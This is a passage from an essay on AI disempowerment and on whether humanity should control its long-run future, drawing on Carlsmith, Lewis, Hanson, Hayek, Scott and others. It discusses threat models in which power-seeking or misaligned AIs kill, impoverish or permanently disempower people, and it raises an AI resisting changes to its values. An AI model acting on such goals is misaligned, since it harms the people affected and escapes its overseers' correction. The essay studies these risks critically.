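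Garfinkel is probably right about what is conceivable, though there is some doubt that the powerful could have little say in their own lives. But this doesn't settle how much misalignment matters. Suppose there is a 30% chance that advanced AI is misaligned, and an 80% chance that most people are miserable if it is. If it is aligned, there is still a 20% chance that bad politics makes them miserable. The total chance of misery is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%. Solving alignment would cut this to 20%, a large improvement that still leaves more than half of the danger. With other numbers, nearly all of the danger could come from misalignment, or nearly all from bad politics. Garfinkel's argument is a good reason not to treat alignment as sufficient, but it gives no reason to think alignment is unimportant.

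### Whether survival and satisfied interests are enough

Suppose AIs kept everyone alive, rich and content forever but never let them decide anything important. The arguments about extinction and incapacitation give no reason to call this a catastrophe, so anyone who thinks it is one has to argue that steering humanity's future matters too.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does count this as a possible existential outcome, though it concedes that doing so involves judging which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Davidson is more favourable to delegation. He argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, that aligned AI could be much better on all three counts, and that refusing to hand decisions over to it might be a grave mistake.

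Part of this disagreement is only apparent. Davidson adds that aligned AI could increase people's effective control. It could, just as hiring good drivers gives a delivery company more control, because the company still chooses where the parcels go and can replace a driver. Similarly, people who hand decisions to an AI but can take them back may still be in control.

The main disagreement is about handing decisions over for good. Suppose people would have lives worth 60 if they kept making the decisions and 90 under AIs that looked after them, but 0 if the AIs ever stopped caring about them. A permanent handover has the higher expected value as long as the chance that the AIs stop caring is below one in three. If people could take the decisions back and return to 60, handing them over would be better however likely the AIs were to stop caring. So anyone who values control only as insurance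 should be willing to give it up to sufficiently reliable AIs, while someone who values it for its own sake would want more than reliability in return.

Bales describes a harder case. Humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and a flourishing civilization, perhaps because its weapons would make an attack too costly, while AIs take the rest of the Milky Way. People would survive, have what they need and still steer their own planet, but they would have no say in what happened around nearly all of the galaxy's 100 billion or more stars. Bales thinks it is hard to separate whether this counts as disempowerment from whether it is bad. The answer may depend on whether the AIs built something morally good and whether morality requires people to use such vast resources well. Humans don't control the galaxy now, so they would lose an opportunity rather than control they already have.

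Most of these authors fear AIs that would kill or impoverish people, and the case against such AIs therefore requires only that survival and interests matter. Steering has to matter only for the argument that a comfortable future could also be a catastrophe. People who summarise the whole worry as "humanity losing control of its future" make it depend on the claim that steering matters, which is the easiest to dispute.

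The last row of the table gives the literal version of that summary. No other row assumes that humanity directs its long-run future now.

| Argument | Who has something to lose | What they have | Does the no-control objection defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Every living person | Their life | No |
| Second species (Ngo) | Humans, compared with other species | First place in shaping the world | No |
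| Power-seeking AI (Carlsmith) | Nearly all people and their institutions | The means to pursue their goals | No, and it may make the argument stronger |
| Domination (Bales) | Individuals | Freedom from illegitimate power | No, though many people lack this freedom already |
| Incapacitation (Bales) | Individuals | The ability to build a good life | No |
| Disenfranchisement (Bales) | Humans, however few | Influence over civilization | No, but it makes the loss smaller |
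| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Most people | Influence that comes from being needed | No |
| Loss of control of an AI (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) | Developers, users and governments | The ability to direct, change or stop the system | No |
| Influence lost beyond restoring (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*) | Humanity, through its institutions | The ability to shape and revise its course | Partly, unless the test is about potential |
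| Powerless elites (Garfinkel) | The most powerful individuals | Influence over their lives and surroundings | No |
| Dissatisfaction (Garfinkel) | Future people | A world they would be content with | No |
| Missed opportunity (Garfinkel) | Humanity | A chance to coordinate | Only if the chance isn't real |
| Humanity loses the control of its future that it has now | Humanity | Direction of its long-run course | Yes, except for a few specific dangers |

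## Whether it is a mistake to want control of the future

People who warn that humanity could lose control of its future assume that such control is worth having. Some critics deny this, whether or not it is possible. They raise four objections: that control over later generations is tyranny, that the wish for it rests on prejudice against outsiders, that nobody knows enough to exercise it, and that wanting to master things is itself a fault. These need separate answers, since a planner who knew enough could still be a tyrant.

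The philosopher Sven Nyholm, in *A new control problem?* (2022), points out that the value of control depends on what someone controls. Self-control is usually good, and many philosophers count it as a virtue, but complete control over another adult is usually wrong, even if the controller means well. Nyholm, who is mainly concerned with robots, thinks the more a robot resembles a person, the more troubling it is to want complete control over it, if only because of what that wish represents. But he thinks control over an AI could be admirable if it amounted to a kind of self-control.

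Humanity's control over its future could be control over one's own life or over other people's. Making a plan to prevent a famine ten years from now is like saving for old age, because the plan mostly affects the people who make it. But a plan for how people will live in the year 3000 affects only other people, who can't object.

### Lewis and the conditioners

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, made the charge of tyranny in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is power that some people hold over others, with nature as the instrument. Whoever owns aeroplanes, for example, can carry other people or bomb them. Similarly, people who learn how to shape human character can use that knowledge on everyone born later.

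Lewis imagined an age, perhaps the hundredth century, that could use breeding and education to make its descendants whatever it pleased. The descendants might have wonderful machines, but the earlier age would have "pre-ordained how they are to use them". He expected a few hundred people in that age to make the decisions, and he called them the conditioners.

Parents and teachers have always tried to shape the young, but Lewis thought the conditioners would have far more power to do so and would no longer believe in any moral law above themselves. He compared two Roman fathers who each teach a son that it is noble to die for his country. One believes it and is passing on what he takes to be the truth, as an old bird teaches a young one to fly. The other doesn't believe it but finds it useful for young men to believe it, so he treats his son the way a poultry-keeper treats chickens.

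Even a worldwide democratic vote wouldn't answer Lewis's objection because, as Carlsmith points out in *On the abolition of man*, the voters would be a tiny share of the people affected. If all 8 billion people alive chose the values of the next 1,000 generations, each of the same size, there would be about one voter for every thousand people living under the result.

Lewis concluded that rule can avoid tyranny only if ruler and ruled both answer to an objective moral law. Carlsmith objects that this gives people a reason to hope for such a law, but no reason to think there is one. Lewis's conclusion also condemns too much. If there is no objective law, it makes a mother who teaches her son to share a tyrant too. She can't avoid this by respecting the values he already has, because a small child doesn't have settled values yet.

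Carlsmith's more interesting reply is that someone can be free even if another person chose what values they would have. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about making paperclips. Someone diverts it to a button that creates Bob, who loves joy and is glad to exist. Bob then gets a machine that can make either paperclips or joy, and he chooses joy, as the person who diverted the boulder expected. Lewis's argument implies that Bob is a slave. Carlsmith thinks Bob is as free as anybody, because nobody has locked him up or altered his mind against his will, and his brain and options could have been exactly the same if his values had come from chance alone. Carlsmith also thinks that creating Bob is very different from breaking into Alice's house and rewiring her brain to give her values like his.

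Even so, the conditioners could still be tyrants. Carlsmith accepts that a dictator who filled the future with happy, loyal copies of himself might be one. It probably matters whether people could act differently if they changed their minds. Bob can decide to make paperclips after all. If his creator had also posted guards to take the machine away as soon as he tried, Bob would be much less free, even if he never tried and never saw the guards. A generation can therefore influence what its descendants want without tyranny, but it comes much closer to tyranny if it also prevents them from acting on any other desires.

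Current AI training looks less like creating Bob, because developers repeatedly adjust the numbers inside a system until it behaves as they want. Carlsmith worries that at some stage a system might matter morally and already have values it doesn't want changed. Continuing to train it would then resemble brainwashing.

### Whether the fear of AI is prejudice

Hanson's complaint is about partiality. Carlsmith reconstructs it roughly like this:

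1. People fear future AIs much more than future humans, because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill, steal and overthrow governments, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless.
2. AIs are no worse than future humans in either respect.
3. So the extra fear is an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

Hanson supports the second step by arguing that firms will design AIs to fill roles that humans fill now, that laws will restrain AIs as they restrain people, and that human values will change greatly anyway. He thinks "hate" and "intolerance" are fair words for the attitude he is criticising.

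Carlsmith thinks Hanson hasn't argued enough for the similarity. An AI could learn to do an accountant's job without caring about anything an accountant cares about, and laws might not protect people once AIs held most of the physical power. He adds that some differences are good reasons for fear, as when a neighbour likes to murder people. Everyone treats some things differently from others, since people eat apples but not babies, and own laptops but not slaves. The fear usually isn't about what AIs are made of. Yudkowsky, for example, would care about the welfare of a conscious machine.

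A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defends another part of the complaint, that people who fear AI often assume AIs would unite against humans. The commenter argues that clever people have never united against everyone else, although they might win, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a side. This seems a fair criticism of any argument that assumes AIs share a purpose just because they are all called "AI", but it would be less reassuring if most AIs had some reason to want humans out of the way.

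If Hanson is right, later humans will hold values that people now would find horrifying even after careful thought. Carlsmith points out that this would be a reason to worry about later humans as well, and perhaps to seek more control. Hanson asks in reply whether people today are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make their descendants more Greek. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because almost anyone, even beings who loved causing suffering, would be glad that nobody prevented the process that produced them.

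He asks instead whether the Greeks themselves would be glad if they understood the result. Aristotle defended slavery. If a good conversation could have persuaded him that he was wrong, making slavery permanent would have defeated his own deeper aims. So even people who care only about their own values have a reason not to make them permanent. But perhaps no conversation would have changed Aristotle's mind. Then he would have had no such reason, and the case against letting him decide would rest on the slaves' interest in being free, which didn't depend on what he would have concluded.

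### From distrust of nature to distrust of everyone

Carlsmith's *Deep atheism and AI risk* describes an attitude he calls deep atheism, which he finds above all in Yudkowsky. A deep atheist denies that a good God made the world, and also doesn't trust nature or intelligence to produce anything good. Nature produced wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive, and intelligence, on this view, only helps an agent get what it already wants. As Carlsmith said in a 2024 lecture at Stanford, a program that becomes extremely good at chess will not decide that it ought to help the meek. Deep atheists don't trust competition either, since it rewards power regardless of how the winner uses it.

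Shaking a box of sand almost never produces a castle. If valuable futures are similarly rare among a vast number of worthless ones, a good future will probably exist only if somebody with the right values builds it. Carlsmith notes that this depends on what counts as good, since nearly every arrangement of the sand is fine for someone who wants only an absence of suffering.

The builder's values may also have to be exactly right. Two people can agree about almost every choice they actually face but disagree completely once anything is possible. These scores are invented:

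| Option | Score for someone who values only pleasure | Score for someone who values only friendship |
|---|---|---|
| A dull evening alone | 1 | 0 |
| Dinner with friends | 6 | 7 |
| A month's holiday with friends | 9 | 9 |
| Endless bliss alone in a machine | 1,000,000 | 0 |

The lover of pleasure and the lover of friendship rank the first three options in the same order, so they could happily share a house. But if the lover of pleasure could rearrange the universe, the lover of friendship would get nothing. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith explains that Yudkowsky fears something similar from an AI whose values are nearly right. If its makers left out people's dislike of boredom, for example, the AI might replay one perfect experience forever.

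But people's values also differ. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a future of perfect experiences inside machines, which Yudkowsky thinks would be nearly worthless. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky should trust them with the future hardly more than he trusts the AI. Two egoists who each want everything for themselves have values that differ even more. Someone who followed this argument to its conclusion would trust only their own current values, because a book or a love affair might change them slightly.

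Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky holds this last view. Carlsmith thinks the assumptions push people towards it unless they question one of them or can show that humans would agree if they thought for long enough. He calls such agreement a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, starts from a less bleak view, which he calls optimistic cosmism. The universe as a whole seems indifferent, but it lets tiny physical systems such as humans understand their surroundings and make parts of them safe. It allows for immune systems and courts, though it might not have. If he is right, people can have a good deal of safety without controlling everything. He admits that the danger from new technology challenges his optimism, because the same features of the universe might also let every civilization destroy itself.

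### What Carlsmith would keep

Hardly anyone could meet the argument's standard, which is that one would be happy for them to rearrange the galaxies as they liked, with nobody able to stop them. People have neighbours who would fail this test, and they manage because no neighbour has that much power. Carlsmith therefore suggests thinking of AI less as a problem of values and more as one of the balance of power, which societies already handle with courts, elections and other checks.

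A commenter on his essay similarly argues that if people were always worse off when the world gained others with different values, everyone should prefer a world of 800 million people to one of 8 billion. Few would, partly because strangers also invent medicines and grow food.

But a balance of power doesn't protect people who have no part in it. If a thousand AIs with different pointless goals kept one another in check, and humans had nothing to trade and no way to defend themselves, the AIs might still agree to divide up everything the humans had. Carlsmith accepts that whatever is good needs some power behind it, but he denies that it needs to rule.

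In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith asks how people with some power should treat those who want different things. ("Clippy" is an AI that wants only paperclips.) He imagines a group of humans who are kind and obey the law, but spend nearly all their money on paperclips. Most people would think this a waste, but in a liberal society it is none of their business.

He uses the case to separate two fears about AI that people usually combine. One is that AIs will kill people, take their property and overthrow their governments. The other is that AIs' values will guide the future and make it worthless. People have long accepted using force against killers and invaders, but they have no comparable tradition of using it against someone whose hobbies seem pointless.

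This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that preventing a catastrophe is the same as dictating an outcome. A government can stop a machine from killing people without having a view on how everyone should live afterwards. Carlsmith applies the distinction even to altering someone's mind. He thinks it would be permissible to shoot a Nazi with a dart that made him permanently kind, if that were the only way to stop him when he was about to kill five children. Carlsmith would see the case very differently if the target were a peaceful woman stacking paperclips in her garden.

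The two fears are harder to tell apart over long periods. Suppose the paperclip collectors own 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 3% a year while everyone else's grows by 1%. They will own half of everything after about 234 years and 99% after about 469, without stealing anything. Other people might then be unable to afford anywhere to live. A state could tax the collectors long before that, and Carlsmith leaves open how much it may tax for such purposes. But if it waited until the collectors owned nearly everything, it might no longer be strong enough to collect the tax.

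### What a planner could know

Friedrich Hayek's objection to central planning was about knowledge. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), he argued that economists had done harm by trying to direct society as an engineer directs a machine. He thought policymakers should act more like gardeners, who provide good conditions for plants without deciding where every leaf will grow. (Alexander's Gardener, who runs the universe for the sake of human values, has a more ambitious job.)

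The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that planners tend to see only what they can measure, and so destroy things they didn't know they depended on. In one of his many examples, German foresters began in the late eighteenth century to replace mixed woodland with straight rows of Norway spruce, which were easier to count and sell. The first crop grew very well, partly because it drew on soil that the old forest had built up, but the second did much worse. The damage took about a century to become obvious, and by then the foresters who planned the change were dead.

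A plan for humanity's long-run future would face the same difficulty on a much larger scale. People needed a century to find out what was wrong with a spruce plantation, so nobody should be confident about a design for the next ten thousand years.

Carlsmith reports that some people hope advanced AI will remove the difficulty, and perhaps even make a planned economy work. It could help a planner keep track of more facts. But other people would have advanced AI too, so the world the planner had to predict would also become more complicated. And some of the knowledge a planner needs doesn't exist until people try things. In 1850, for example, nobody could have told a planner how much they would value recorded music.

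The charge is much weaker against efforts to prevent a specific harm. The people who eradicated smallpox didn't need to know how the survivors would live, and they could change their method when they found a better one. Scott accepted some planning, and advised planners to take small steps, expect surprises and prefer changes they can undo. His examples are therefore a strong argument against fixing distant outcomes in advance, and some support for control that can correct itself.

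Attempts to prevent a disaster can still go wrong through ignorance. A government might overestimate a technology's danger, ban it, and deprive people of a cure. If it can lift the ban, it will probably learn from some of its mistakes. The decision is harder when waiting for better evidence could have irreversible results, such as everyone's death in the disaster.

### The wish for mastery

The political philosopher Michael Sandel and the sociologist Hartmut Rosa would see something wrong with wanting to master the future, even if the person who wanted it knew enough, treated everyone fairly and left people free.

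In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), Sandel considers parents who choose their children's genes to make them taller or more musical. He objects mainly to the parents' "drive to mastery", which leaves too little room for accepting a child as a gift. He doesn't think the main problem is the child's loss of freedom, since no child chooses their own genes. He also fears that genetic control would weaken solidarity. Healthy people share the cost of insurance with sick people partly because nobody knows who will fall ill. If everyone could choose or foresee their own health, the healthy might feel they owed the sick nothing.

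Rosa's *The Uncontrollability of the World* (2020) begins with the first snow of winter, which is a joy partly because nobody can order it. Rosa thinks that people feel most alive when something outside them affects them and they respond, an experience he calls resonance, and that they can't have this with things completely under their command. Modern societies try to make everything visible, reachable, manageable and useful. According to Rosa, people then stop experiencing resonance with the world, and what they can't control returns in more frightening forms, such as nuclear disasters.

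If this is right, perfect control of the future would be a loss even for the people who held it. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this view in *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He distinguishes accepting things only because one is too weak to change them from taking joy in not being in charge. Someone with unlimited power would have no reason for that kind of acceptance, but might miss the joy.

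Yet some things seem to deserve no acceptance. Carlsmith gives smallpox and invading armies as examples, and praises the anger that Yudkowsky expressed when his brother died at nineteen. Carlsmith also distinguishes love from trust. A father can love his five-year-old son without letting him manage the family's money, and people can love the world while guarding against what it might do to them. Sandel would probably agree about smallpox, since he thinks medicine respects natural abilities by letting them flourish.

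Rosa's and Sandel's arguments may be more relevant to which future people should aim for than to whether they should aim for one. Nobody should want to schedule the first snow, but many places will stop having snow if the climate keeps warming. People can prevent that only by limiting emissions from power stations, cars and farms around the world, so preserving something they don't control would require them to control many other things.

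### A constitution that later people can change

Thomas Jefferson had a more practical version of Lewis's worry. In 1789 he wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, so no generation has a right to bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and proposed that every constitution and law lapse after that time. Madison replied that this would cause repeated turmoil, and that the living owe the dead something for the improvements they inherit.

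The US Constitution is a middle case. Americans live under rules that people wrote in the eighteenth century, but they can amend those rules and have done so 27 times. Unlike the people shaped by Lewis's conditioners, they can reject what earlier people wanted. The framers still influence American life, but only until enough people want to end that influence.

How much support an amendment requires greatly affects how long a bad rule is likely to last, even when a constitution formally allows amendment. An amendment to the US Constitution needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, so 13 of the 50 can block it, and the 13 least populous contain less than 5% of the population. Suppose each generation has a 30% chance of repealing a bad rule. The chance that the rule survives ten generations is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If the procedure is so demanding that each generation has only a 1% chance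 of repealing it, the rule has about a 90% chance of surviving that long.

American slavery shows what can happen when people try to put a rule beyond amendment. The original US Constitution forbade any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. In March 1861, Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently stopped it from abolishing slavery in the states. Only a few states ratified it, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery instead. Without the Civil War, the slave states would have blocked the Thirteenth Amendment.

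It might be good to lock in a ban on slavery, but the members of Congress who voted for the 1861 amendment also thought they had good reasons, and whoever is in charge can use any available method of making rules permanent. If a good rule can be repealed, people might repeal it, but a permanent bad rule harms everyone who will ever live under it, and they never consented to it and can't correct it. That is the main moral argument against lock-in, and it applies to well-meaning people too. Carlsmith thinks civilization should become far wiser before it makes any irrevocable choice about its long-run course.

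A permanent rule is easier to defend if it protects later generations' freedom to choose. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests letting each generation undo anything from the past, as long as it leaves the next generation the same power. Germany's 1949 constitution has a similar clause, which forbids any amendment abolishing democracy or the protection of human dignity. The clause limits Germans' freedom, since they cannot legally hand power to a dictator for good, but without it they could legally take away the freedom of everyone after them.

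Sharing control and keeping it reversible thus answer much of Lewis's charge and a fair amount of Scott's, but they do less for people who are outnumbered. A majority can oppress a minority for decades under a constitution that everyone has an equal right to amend, and the minority may find little comfort in knowing that their great-grandchildren could change it.

### Leaving it alone

Carlsmith asks what would shape the future's values if scrupulous people decided it was safest not to influence them at all. It could be forces that nobody directs, such as chance and natural selection, or people with fewer scruples, who have no better claim to decide.

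He grants that undirected forces can't dominate anyone the way a dictator can, and that many people reasonably mind an injury from another person more than the same injury from an accident. But selection doesn't favour what is good for people, and it could eliminate Bostrom's music lovers with no tyrant involved.

This reply works best against refusing to steer at all. It doesn't show that steering is better in any particular case, because selection can be weak and planners can be terrible. If the most likely planner is someone like Stalin, leaving things to chance may well be better. People also have many choices between planning everything and planning nothing. A mother can't avoid influencing what her daughter cares about, even by silence, but she can give her reasons, let her daughter meet people who disagree, and accept it when her daughter grows up to want something else.

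Even people who only wanted to leave choices open for later generations would need some control, because they would have to stop others from taking those choices away. Germany's ban on certain constitutional amendments protects later voters only because judges can strike down amendments that break it and officials obey the judges. A similar rule for the whole world would need someone able to enforce it against the most powerful states and companies, and at present nobody can.
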